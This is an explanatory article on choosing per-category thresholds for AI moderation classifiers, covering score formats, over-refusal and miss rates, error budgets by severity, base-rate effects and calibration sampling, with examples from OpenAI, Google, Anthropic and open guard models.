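# Setting thresholds across many harm categories in AI moderation classifiers

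## What a moderation classifier reports and how thresholds turn it into a decision

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a piece of content and estimates whether it contains various kinds of harm, such as hate speech, sexual material or instructions for violence. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social platforms use these models to filter far more material than people could read. Each item the classifier checks may be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, a post or an image. The classifier typically returns a numerical score for each category of harm, and the system flags the item in a category if the score is at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. Choosing one threshold is a familiar problem in statistics, but choosing ten at once is harder because an item usually has to score below every threshold to be allowed.

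A classifier needs to catch different things in prompts and in responses. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained one model at Meta to check both prompts and responses as separate tasks. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The prompt is safe but the response falls under criminal planning, so a filter on prompts alone would miss it. Some operators therefore set separate thresholds for the two. Alibaba's AAIG team did this in *PGuard* (2026), and also set separate thresholds for plain text and for text with images.

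The time available for a decision also varies. PGuard scores a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the chatbot is still writing, so an application can interrupt the response. A platform that reviews its users' posts has more time. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* distinguishes safety filters, which make a fast safe-or-unsafe decision, from content moderation, which can run later and sort posts into detailed categories.

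### One output in full

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free classifier, contains the complete output for a single frame of a war film. The model covers thirteen categories. Six are broad (harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content, violence) and seven are narrower variants, such as threatening hate or graphic violence. Five of the thirteen rows are enough to show how the output works:

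| Category | Score | Category flag | Input the score applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.860 | yes | image |
| violence/graphic | 0.377 | no | image |
| harassment/threatening | 0.002 | no | none |
| self-harm | 0.001 | no | image |
| sexual/minors | 0.0000002 | no | none |

OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the input contains content in the category. A violence score of 0.860 therefore means that the war film frame very probably depicts violence, not that the violence is severe. A threshold converts the score into the category flag, which is a yes or no. The output doesn't include OpenAI's thresholds, but if each flag comes only from comparing the score with a threshold, the threshold for violence is 0.860 or lower and the threshold for graphic violence is above 0.377.

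The output also has one field for the item as a whole, named "flagged", and for this frame it is true. The reference page for the service, OpenAI's *Moderations*, defines that field as "Whether any of the below categories are flagged". An operator who blocks every item with a true value there is applying the any-flag rule. Write s_k(x) for the score of item x in category k, and t_k for that category's threshold. The rule is then:

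block x if s_k(x) ≥ t_k for at least one category k.

When all categories share one threshold t, flagging an item if any category's score passes the threshold is the same as comparing the largest score with t. Inan and colleagues used the largest score when they needed a single score per item from services that report many.

Suppose a film archive uses the classifier and finds the violence flag useless. It raises the violence threshold to 0.90, and that flag disappears. If the archive has set graphic violence at 0.35, though, the system still blocks the frame, now through the other category. (The two overlap by definition, which complicates any attempt to combine their thresholds.)

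OpenAI checks for sexual content involving minors only in text, so the tiny score in that row for an image carries no information, and no threshold on it would catch an illegal picture. Only the column of input types shows this limit. OpenAI states that text-only categories return a score of 0 when the input is only an image, but its own example has very small positive numbers, which makes the gap easier to overlook.

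Flagged content doesn't have to be blocked. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and points out that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. Developers who set their own thresholds also have to expect the scores to shift when OpenAI upgrades the model.

### Which outputs can carry a threshold per category

The thirteen scores for the war-film frame add up to about 1.24, which is possible because each category is a separate yes/no question. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open classifier that scores 14 harm categories the same way. For each category, the network produces a raw number z_k, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, p_k = 1/(1 + e^(−z_k)), which does not depend on the raw numbers of the other categories. Separate probabilities are the most convenient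 output for an operator, who can move the hate threshold without changing any other category's flags.

A classifier can flag an item as unsafe even when no label reaches the threshold. GLiGuard uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and when no label reaches it, the software returns the label with the highest probability. One of the labels is "benign", but if hate is at 0.4 and benign at 0.3, the software returns hate and the item counts as unsafe. Raising the thresholds in such a system would release fewer items than the operator expects.

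Other classifiers make a single choice among categories. They use the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which makes the probabilities sum to 1, so raising one category's probability lowers the total for the rest. The streaming model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) picks its harm category this way. An operator can still put a threshold on each probability, as *PGuard* does with a multi-class classifier for each group of categories. However, these thresholds can miss items that belong to two categories at once, because the probability is split between them. For example, a post that is equally hateful and violent might get probabilities of 0.48 for hate, 0.48 for violence and 0.04 for safe. Thresholds of 0.5 on each category would let it through, although its total probability of harm is 0.96.

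Severity levels instead measure how bad the content is. Microsoft grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Operators can choose a different threshold for each category, but only at these levels. The main version of Qwen3Guard has only three levels, safe, controversial and unsafe, so the operator decides only how to treat controversial content. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that gives each item one category and one severity score from 0 to 100. They suggest thresholds of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. An operator could vary the threshold by category, but if an item contains a second kind of harm, the model gives no separate score for it.

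Ding and colleagues tested whether a classifier's probability can stand in for severity if the threshold is moved. Their annotators sorted 4,000 items into five severity tiers, and the team re-tuned the thresholds of existing open classifiers for strict, moderate and loose policies. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score (a combined measure of how many flags are right and how many harms the classifier catches) dropped 19.2% from the strict policy to the loose one. Some of that drop is probably due to the mix of test items. Half are benign and the rest divide evenly among four tiers, so the share of violating items falls from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall with it for any imperfect classifier. Still, there is no reason to expect a model's confidence that an item is harmful to match how harmful the item is, and the result fits that.

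The last kind of output is text. Llama Guard is a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Behind the written word is a probability. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the raw numbers, or logits, that their own guard model assigns to the two candidate words and compute

p_unsafe = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)).

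They then compare this with a single threshold, for which they suggest 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with 0.3 being the strictest. The threshold applies to the item as a whole, so it can't be adjusted separately for each category.

Category scores can still be recovered from such a model, but each method has a drawback. Inan and colleagues put one category at a time into Llama Guard's instructions and read the verdict, so ten categories take ten runs. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) instead derives the scores from the probabilities of the model's written answers. The simplest method takes the probability of each category code as the model writes it, so codes it never writes get no score. A better method adds up the probabilities of all likely answers that contain a given code. For Llama Guard 3, this raised the AUROC, the chance that a random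 item from a category outscores a random item from outside it, from 0.777 to 0.906 on the paper's own test set and from 0.640 to 0.805 on BeaverTails, a public one. But every item in the paper's own set violates at least two categories, so that result doesn't measure false flags on benign items, and exploring many possible answers may be too slow for live traffic.

### Blocking levels in Google's Gemini

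Developers who build on Google's Gemini models choose from named levels instead of setting numeric thresholds. *Safety settings*, the current guide to the Gemini API, lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety filters). The filter rates each item's probability of being unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, the developer picks "Block few" (high only), "Block some" (medium and high), "Block most" (everything except negligible) or "Off".

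The default setting for Gemini 2.5 and all later models is Off, because Google considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. A developer who sets a level only for hate speech therefore has a working threshold for only one of the five categories. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for cloud customers, also gives Off as the default for recent models, but a request template further down the same page labels the medium level as the default.

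The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of its severity. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may well have the higher probability of being unsafe, although most readers would consider the second worse. A filter based on probability could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

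For Cloud customers, the filter assigns each category both a probability score and a severity score. The default method, which Google names "SEVERITY", blocks when either score reaches the chosen level, so at the same level it blocks at least as much as the method that uses probability alone. In Google's sample output, the filter blocks a response for dangerous content, with a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium). The same response has a hate-speech probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a hate-speech severity of 0.28 (low). If hate speech were set to "block low and above", only the default method would flag the response for that category too.

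Developers cannot adjust some filters. Google always blocks content that endangers children and, for cloud customers, responses that expose sensitive personal data. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, also lists permanent protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These filters can block benign content, so a developer who measures refusals across the whole system will count some that no setting can remove.

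Developers who want thresholds finer than three steps need numeric scores, which Google returns only through its cloud platform. The setting to use there is "BLOCK_NONE", which stops automatic blocking but keeps the ratings, whereas "Off" discards them.

### Over-refusal and misses

Thresholds can lead to two kinds of error. Over-refusal is blocking a benign item, one that belongs to no harm category, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign items that the system blocks. A miss is leaving every category unflagged on a violating item, one that belongs to at least one category, and the miss rate is the share of violating items that get through. Under the any-flag rule, the system can get one category wrong and still correctly block the item. For example, if human reviewers judged the war-film frame to be graphic, the classifier would have made a label-level miss at 0.377, but the violence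 flag would still block the frame.

With a single category and threshold t, the two rates are

over-refusal rate = P(score ≥ t, given a benign item)
miss rate = P(score < t, given a violating item).

Raising the threshold t can only lower the number of benign items blocked and raise the number of violating items missed. In an invented example with 1,000 benign and 100 violating items, the system might block 80 benign items and miss 5 violating ones at a threshold of 0.3, but block 10 and miss 35 at 0.7. Moving the threshold cannot improve both figures, so improving both requires a classifier that separates the two groups better.

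How well a classifier separates harmful from harmless content varies a good deal by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports areas under the precision-recall curve ranging from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure summarizes performance over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Rare categories tend to score lower whatever the quality of the model, so the gap may overstate the difference in how well the classifier handles these two categories. Even so, a threshold of 0.5 is unlikely to mean the same thing in both.

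Letting more of a classifier's outputs trigger a flag, like lowering its thresholds, causes more content to be flagged. Zaratiana and colleagues tested three rules for GLiGuard. The first used only its overall safe/unsafe verdict, the second also flagged content if any harm category was detected, and the third added any sign of a jailbreak. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the F1 score rose from 95.8 to 99.0 and then 99.3. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which contains more borderline material, it fell from 73.0 to 69.0 and then 66.9 as false flags increased.

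Whether a stricter or looser threshold scores better depends on how the test set was labelled. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model with controversial prompts counted as unsafe (strict) and as safe (loose). On Aegis, a test set with a cautious labelling policy, strict mode scores 90.8 and loose mode 76.3. On OpenAI's more permissive set, loose mode scores 80.7 and strict mode 68.3. Both modes use the same model outputs and differ only in where the threshold is set.

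## Deciding which errors to limit, and by how much

An operator has to decide how much error to accept before choosing any thresholds. "At most 5% errors" is too ambiguous to serve as an error budget, because it could mean 5% of benign items, 5% of violating items or 5% of blocked items, and each reading leads to different thresholds. Using several categories adds more possible readings, since one item can carry several correct flags and several false ones.

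### Six error rates on one small table

For each item, let Z be the set of categories it truly belongs to and C the set the system flags. The table below uses invented data for six items and three categories: hate, violence and self-harm.

| Item | True categories (Z) | Flagged categories (C) | Missed categories | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about the weather | none | none | 0 | 0 |
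| 2. History lesson on a massacre | none | hate, violence | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Threat to punch a neighbour | violence | violence | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Ethnic insult with the phrase "dying of laughter" | hate | hate, violence, self-harm | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Call to attack worshippers | hate, violence | violence | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Tips for hiding an eating disorder | self-harm | none | 1 | 0 |

Write #C for the number of categories in C, C − Z for the false flags, Z − C for the missed categories, ∅ for the empty set and E for an average over items. The main error rates are then:

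| Error rate | Formula | Value in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate | P(C ≠ ∅, given Z = ∅) | 1 of 2 benign items = 50% |
| Miss rate | P(C = ∅, given Z ≠ ∅) | 1 of 4 violating items = 25% |
| Label-level miss rate | E[#(Z − C)] / E[#Z] | 2 of 5 true categories = 40% |
| Expected number of false flags | E[#(C − Z)] | 4 flags over 6 items = 0.67 per item |
| Family-wise error rate | P(#(C − Z) ≥ 1) | 2 of 6 items = 33% |
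| False discovery rate | E[#(C − Z) / max(#C, 1)] | (2/2 + 2/3) / 6 = 28% |

Items 4 and 5 account for much of the difference. Item 5 is only a label-level miss, because the violence flag still blocks it. Item 4 should be blocked, so its two false flags don't count as over-refusal, though they do count in the last three rows. Those false flags are harmless if the system only blocks, but if a self-harm flag also sends the user a helpline number, someone who posted an insult gets a puzzling message.

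The last three rates always come in the same order. The false discovery rate can't exceed the family-wise error rate, because the share of an item's flags that are false is at most 1, and is zero when the item has no false flags. The family-wise error rate can't exceed the expected number of false flags. On benign items every flag is false, so the family-wise error rate, the false discovery rate and the over-refusal rate are equal.

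*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of false flags. It starts from standard conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one with high probability but, on hard inputs, may also contain many wrong ones. The paper's method instead finds as many true labels as possible while limiting either the expected number of false ones or the probability of more than k of them. (With k = 0, the second limit is on the family-wise error rate.) The leading example is drug screening, where each false candidate uses up laboratory time. Similarly, when a moderation team's reviewers check every flag, each false one uses up their time.

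Their measure of success needs care when applied to moderation, however. It is the share of an item's true labels that the classifier finds, averaged over all items, and an item with no true labels scores zero. If 1% of traffic violates the rules, even a perfect classifier would score only 1%. An operator should average over violating items only.

Methods for setting thresholds differ in which error rates they limit. Multiple-testing procedures limit the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, and conformal risk control can limit rates such as the miss rate.

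### Why rare harm makes so many blocks wrong

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 messages a day and checks each one for 10 categories of harm. One percent of the messages are violating, so 10,000 are violating and 990,000 are benign. If the system catches 90% of the violating messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the benign ones (its over-refusal rate), it makes 9,000 correct blocks and 9,900 wrong ones, so fewer than half of its blocks are right.

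The two percentages have very different bases: 1% of a huge group is more than 90% of a small one. If π is the share of messages that violate, r the share of those that the system catches and f the over-refusal rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Keeping r at 90% and f at 1% and changing only how common harm is gives:

| Share of messages violating | Correct blocks a day | Wrong blocks a day | Share of blocks correct |
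|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

The first row resembles a typical test set, with about as many violating items as benign ones. The share of blocks that are correct on such a set is a poor estimate of the share in live traffic. The over-refusal and miss rates are better estimates, as long as the benign and violating items in the test set are similar to those in live traffic.

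Catching every violating message would raise the service's share of correct blocks only from 47.6% to 50.3%, while cutting the over-refusal rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90.1%. OpenAI's new image classifier for child sexual abuse material also improves accuracy by reducing false flags. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images. If 52 flags find as many abusive images as 100 did before, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, close to OpenAI's own estimate of about twice.

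The false discovery rate is easy to misread when it is averaged message by message. For the invented service, that average is under 2% even though 52% of the day's blocks are wrong, because almost every message has no flags and counts as zero. An operator who wants to limit the share of wrong blocks has to treat the whole day's decisions as one set, and should state this in the budget.

A change of denominator can even reverse a comparison between two systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has results for an image generator in two modes, tested with prompts written to provoke forbidden images:

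| Mode | Images generated | Violating images | Violating images missed | Miss rate | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 27 | 3.9% | 99.1% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 58 | 12.5% | 99.2% |

The filters miss three times as large a share of violating images in thinking mode, but that mode still has a slightly higher share of safe outputs because it produces far fewer violating images. Someone judging the whole product needs the last column, but someone setting the filters' thresholds needs the miss rate, because the last column depends heavily on what the image model generates.

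### Over-refusal rates in production

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published live-traffic figures for classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

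Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same number as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but strictly it is the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones. If harmful queries are rare, the difference is small and the true over-refusal rate can hardly be above 0.05%. On the invented service, that rate would mean about 500 blocks a day for one area of harm.

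The announcement also describes the result as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the drop is about 32% when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for their own version of the previous-generation system. Two of their intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The final design's advantages are that it needs much less computation and resists attacks better.

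When Anthropic introduced the first generation of its classifier, it described the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals as not statistically significant. Statistical significance depends on the size of the sample as well as on the classifier's effect. At a million messages a day, an increase of that size would mean about 3,800 extra refusals.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is per session, not per message. If each session had 20 messages and each affected session had one trigger, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of messages. The figure also includes correct triggers, and when a safeguard triggers, the user still gets an answer from a less capable model. Comparing this figure with the 0.05% therefore doesn't show which system is stricter.

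### Averages that hide a category

The distribution behind the 5% figure is also very uneven. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would have met the safeguard constantly, while someone using the model for code might never have seen it. An August update cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to the weaker model) by about 85%.

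Misses can hide in the same way. Suppose the invented service improves its miss rate to 5%, so that it misses 500 of its 10,000 violating messages a day. Suppose too that each violating message belongs to just one category and that one rare category accounts for 1% of them, or 100 messages. The system could miss all 100. It would then have 400 misses left for the other 9,900 messages, a rate of 4.04%, and the total would still be right:

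0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 4.04% = 5%.

A system could miss every violation in any category that makes up less than 5% of violations and still meet a 5% limit on its overall miss rate. Tuning the system to that rate makes this more likely, because a threshold that catches nothing in a rare category raises the rate only slightly and avoids false flags.

An overall miss rate can also hide differences between groups of people. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examined the results that OpenAI published for its abuse-image classifier. The main signal missed about 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups. The gap may be different in real use if the test images don't represent real ones well. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other developers of such classifiers don't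 publish the figures needed for a comparison.

### Macro and micro averages

There are two common ways to average a rate over categories. A micro average pools all the category decisions and computes one rate, so common categories dominate. A macro average computes a rate for each category and weights all categories equally.

In the six-item table, the label-level miss rate is 50% for hate, 0% for violence and 100% for self-harm. The macro average is therefore 50%, while the micro average is 2 of 5, or 40%. The relative gap is wider on the invented service, where one category is missed entirely and the other nine have a miss rate of 4.04%. There, the micro average is 5% and the macro average is 13.6%.

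The micro average is better for estimating how much harm gets through in total, and the macro average is better for checking whether a classifier works across its categories. But a few lucky or unlucky results can move the macro average, because a category with five test items counts as much as one with five thousand. Even with an average of 13.6%, a category could fail completely, so an operator who wants to rule that out needs a limit for each category.

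In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B and measured both averages on a benchmark with 15 categories of harm. On unsafe items from sources it hadn't trained on, the model's F1 score was 46.38 by the micro average and 28.93 by the macro average. On sources it had trained on, the two were close, at 70.35 and 68.80. The new sources therefore seem to have hurt some categories much more than others, although a few categories with hardly any test items could have a similar effect.

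The choice of average can also change which system scores higher. In the same test, a fine-tuned ShieldGemma 9B (Google's open guard model) scored 44.25 on the micro average, while a system that sends each item to specialised classifiers scored 37.79. On the macro average, the specialised system scored higher, with 26.23 to ShieldGemma's 24.52.

Mo and colleagues also found that 35.17% of the unsafe items in their benchmark belong to more than one category. A classifier can flag nearly all such items as unsafe and still miss many of the categories they belong to. An operator who only blocks content can limit just the share of unsafe items missed entirely, but one who reports some categories to the authorities, or routes them to specialist reviewers, also needs to limit the share of categories missed.

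### Setting budgets by severity

Over-refusal mostly affects people whose legitimate messages resemble harmful ones, as many in biology do. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Misses often affect people outside the conversation, such as the child in an image or the target of a threat. Blocked users can complain to the operator about a threshold, but these people can't, so complaints are a poor guide to the right balance between over-refusal and misses.

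An operator can make the tradeoff more explicit by deciding how many wrong blocks it would accept to stop one more violating message. If a miss is L times as bad as a wrong block, blocking is worthwhile when the probability that the message violates is at least 1/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for L = 1 and about 3% for L = 30. Nobody can put an exact number on L for child abuse or hate speech, but an operator can usually sort categories into a few tiers and give each tier its own error limits.

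Here is one way to divide the invented service's daily budgets of 1,000 misses and 9,900 wrong blocks. For simplicity, each message counts in at most one tier.

| Tier | Categories | Violating messages a day | Miss budget | Share of benign messages the tier may block | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (e.g. child sexual exploitation) | 2 | 100 | 1% | 0.3% | 99 | 2,970 |
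| Serious (e.g. threats) | 4 | 2,900 | 5% | 0.4% | 2,755 | 3,960 |
| Lesser (e.g. insults) | 4 | 7,000 | 12% | 0.3% | 6,160 | 2,970 |

The miss budgets apply to each category separately, so a tier's average can't hide a high miss rate in one category. If the system uses up every budget, it misses 986 violating messages, just within the overall limit. The critical tier accounts for almost a third of the wrong blocks but only 1% of the violations. It makes thirty wrong blocks for each correct one, which may be tolerable if a block means refusing a message, but not if it means closing an account or reporting someone to the police.

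The number of errors to allow should therefore depend partly on what happens after a flag. Anthropic could use a very broad biology filter partly because another model still answered flagged questions. The company justified the breadth on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, and said that the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. The right error limit can also change with the model that the filter protects. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable in that area, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

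An operator may be unable to meet the error limits it sets, because moving a category's threshold only trades misses against false flags. Severe categories are often harder to classify. In OpenAI's published test results for its moderation model, all seven narrower categories have a smaller area under the precision-recall curve than the broad category they belong to. Instructions for self-harm, for instance, score 0.673, against 0.841 for self-harm in general. Even if rarity explains part of the gap, an operator who sets the strictest limits on misses for these categories should expect more wrong blocks.

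A second check can reduce the false refusals that come with a low threshold. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 5.5% of queries to a stronger one, and the two together flagged 0.05%. A false flag at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low and apply the limit on over-refusals to the final decision.

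## Preparing the calibration data and checking the scores

An error budget describes live traffic, but an operator can test it only on items already labeled with their true categories. These items make up the calibration set, which the operator uses to choose the thresholds. None of them should come from the classifier's training data, because classifiers usually score items they were trained on more accurately than new ones.

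The benign part of the set should be a random sample of real benign traffic, since the over-refusal rate depends heavily on which benign items it covers. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen guard models on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard, an open guard model, wrongly flagged 23% of them. On a service where people mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets, the rate would probably be much lower. An operator of such a service who tuned the thresholds to block only 1% of PHTest would miss harm unnecessarily.

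Annotators should check every item for every category. Labelling one set of items only for hate and another only for self-harm costs less, but a "non-hate" item may still contain a threat, so nobody can tell whether blocking it is an error. Separate sets also can't show how the categories' errors overlap. If the hate and violence thresholds each flag 1% of benign items, together they block between 1% and 2%, depending on how many items both flag.

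The operator also has to score the items exactly as the live system would. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on seven public benchmarks. In a check on four models and three benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions. In four of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, the swap turned a tendency to flag too much into a tendency to flag too little, or the reverse.

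### Finding rare harm without distorting the rates

A random sample of traffic contains very few violating items. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and threatening hate in 0.017%. To get enough training examples, they labelled a mix of randomly chosen prompts, prompts that their current model scored above a threshold, and prompts that it scored close to 0.5. For rare kinds of harm, this found as many as 22 times more violating items than random sampling.

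Such a sample distorts the error rates, because it contains too many high-scoring items. An operator can correct for this by recording each item's probability of selection, q_i, and giving the item the weight w_i = 1/q_i. Then

estimated miss rate = (sum of w_i over missed violating items) / (sum of w_i over all violating items).

Suppose the service with a million messages a day labels 1,000 messages from above its blocking threshold and 1,000 from below:

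| Messages | Number | Labelled | Weight | Violating messages found | Estimated violating messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Allowed | 980,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1 | 980 |

The estimated miss rate is 980 of 9,980, or 9.8%. Without the weights it would be 1 of 451, or 0.2%.

The weighted estimate is still imprecise because it depends on the one violating message that the annotators found among the allowed ones. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 0%, and if they had found two, it would have been 17.9%. The operator should therefore label many more allowed messages. It can sample more heavily from those just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as every allowed message has some chance of selection. The operator can't detect misses from violating items that it found only through their high scores.

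*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* applies this kind of sampling on a platform.

This 2026 paper describes a system in which a model's scores guide the random selection of items and a language model labels the chosen items. The platform gets a daily estimate, with a confidence interval, of how common violating content is.

### Why benchmark and synthetic items can mislead

Guarantees about new items usually assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration items together with new ones wouldn't change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, only chance decides which items are in the calibration set. Weighting the calibration items can correct for a selection rule that the operator knows, but not for differences that nobody has measured.

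Public benchmarks differ from live traffic. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's production prompts were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Models trained on the public data did poorly on the production prompts. Labelling policies also vary between benchmarks, as Qwen3Guard's results on Aegis and OpenAI's test set showed.

Synthetic items have a similar problem. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write self-harm posts from templates that specified details such as the narrator, the writing level and a word to include. Synthetic examples helped them train the classifier on rare categories, but a threshold should be set using the scores of real posts. If people write about self-harm more obliquely than a model does, their posts will get lower scores, and a threshold that catches every synthetic post will miss many real ones. An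 operator with no real examples of a category can use synthetic ones to set a provisional threshold, but can't use them to estimate what share of real harmful posts it will miss.

### How many violating items each category needs

Suppose a category's true miss rate is p. The probability of finding no misses among n independent violating items is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim "below 5%" at 95% confidence, the operator needs enough items that a miss rate of 5% would produce no misses at most 5% of the time:

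0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

That means 59 items. The same calculation for "below 1%" gives 299, and a handy approximation is 3/p. If the operator does find misses, it needs more items to support the same claim:

| Misses found | Items needed for "below 5%" | Items needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The smallest sample is rarely the best choice. A category with a true miss rate of 2% is well within a 5% budget, but it has only a 30% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 59 items. With 181 items and up to four misses allowed, its chance of passing is about 70%. The operator has to pick a row in advance, because adding items after each failure until the results fit some row raises the chance of wrongly claiming that a category is within budget.

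These counts also work if the operator uses the items to set the threshold at a rank chosen in advance, such as the lowest score among 59 violating items. If the operator instead tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, the counts no longer work, and that threshold needs a test on fresh items.

If the claims for ten categories are all to hold at once, each category needs a larger sample. With a 5% chance of error in each claim, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. Limiting the chance of error to 0.5% per claim keeps that overall chance at or below 5%, however the categories' scores are correlated. Each category then needs 104 items without a miss to support a claim that its miss rate is below 5%, or 528 for below 1%. An item that belongs to two categories counts towards both.

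Random sampling soon becomes impractical for rare categories. If a category appears once in 100,000 items, the operator needs to label about 5.9 million random items to find 59 examples on average, and about 7.2 million to be 95% sure of finding at least 59. At ten seconds per item, labelling 5.9 million would take more than 16,000 hours. At the rates that Markov and colleagues observed, finding 59 examples would take about 147,500 prompts for self-harm and 347,000 for threatening hate.

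Sampling by score reduces this work, but weighted items carry less information than the same number of random ones. Their effective number is commonly approximated as (Σw_i)² / Σw_i². By this formula, the 451 violating messages in the earlier example are equivalent to about 87 random ones. An operator who still can't find enough examples should make a weaker claim. For example, 14 items without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 20%.

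Benign items are much easier to collect, but it takes 5,990 of them, with none wrongly blocked, to support a claim that the over-refusal rate is below 0.05%, about the share of live traffic that Anthropic's classifier flagged. Some of the multiple-testing methods covered later require more benign items.

### How wrong labels move a threshold

These sample sizes assume correct labels. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, measured how often labels from guard models are wrong. They ran three such models on requests and responses that two existing benchmarks had already labelled, grouped the results by how far the models agreed, and counted how many items in each group the benchmarks had labelled unsafe:

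| Verdict of the three models | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Disputed, leaning safe | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Disputed, leaning unsafe | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| All unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Agreement among models is informative, but even unanimous verdicts are sometimes wrong. Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes in the benchmarks. Violations are rarer in ordinary traffic, so a unanimous "safe" would be wrong less often there, and a unanimous "unsafe" would be wrong more often.

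Benign items that annotators mislabel as violating push the threshold down. Suppose 100 items are labeled "threat", but five are harmless and have scores near zero. Those five use up a 5% miss budget, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch every real threat. With six such items, no useful threshold meets the budget.

When annotators mislabel violating items as benign, the threshold is set too high. Suppose 50 of 10,000 items labeled benign are really violating and score high. A 1% over-refusal budget allows 100 blocked items, and the mislabeled ones take up half of it. The operator then chooses a threshold that blocks only 50 truly benign items and misses more harm than it would with correct labels.

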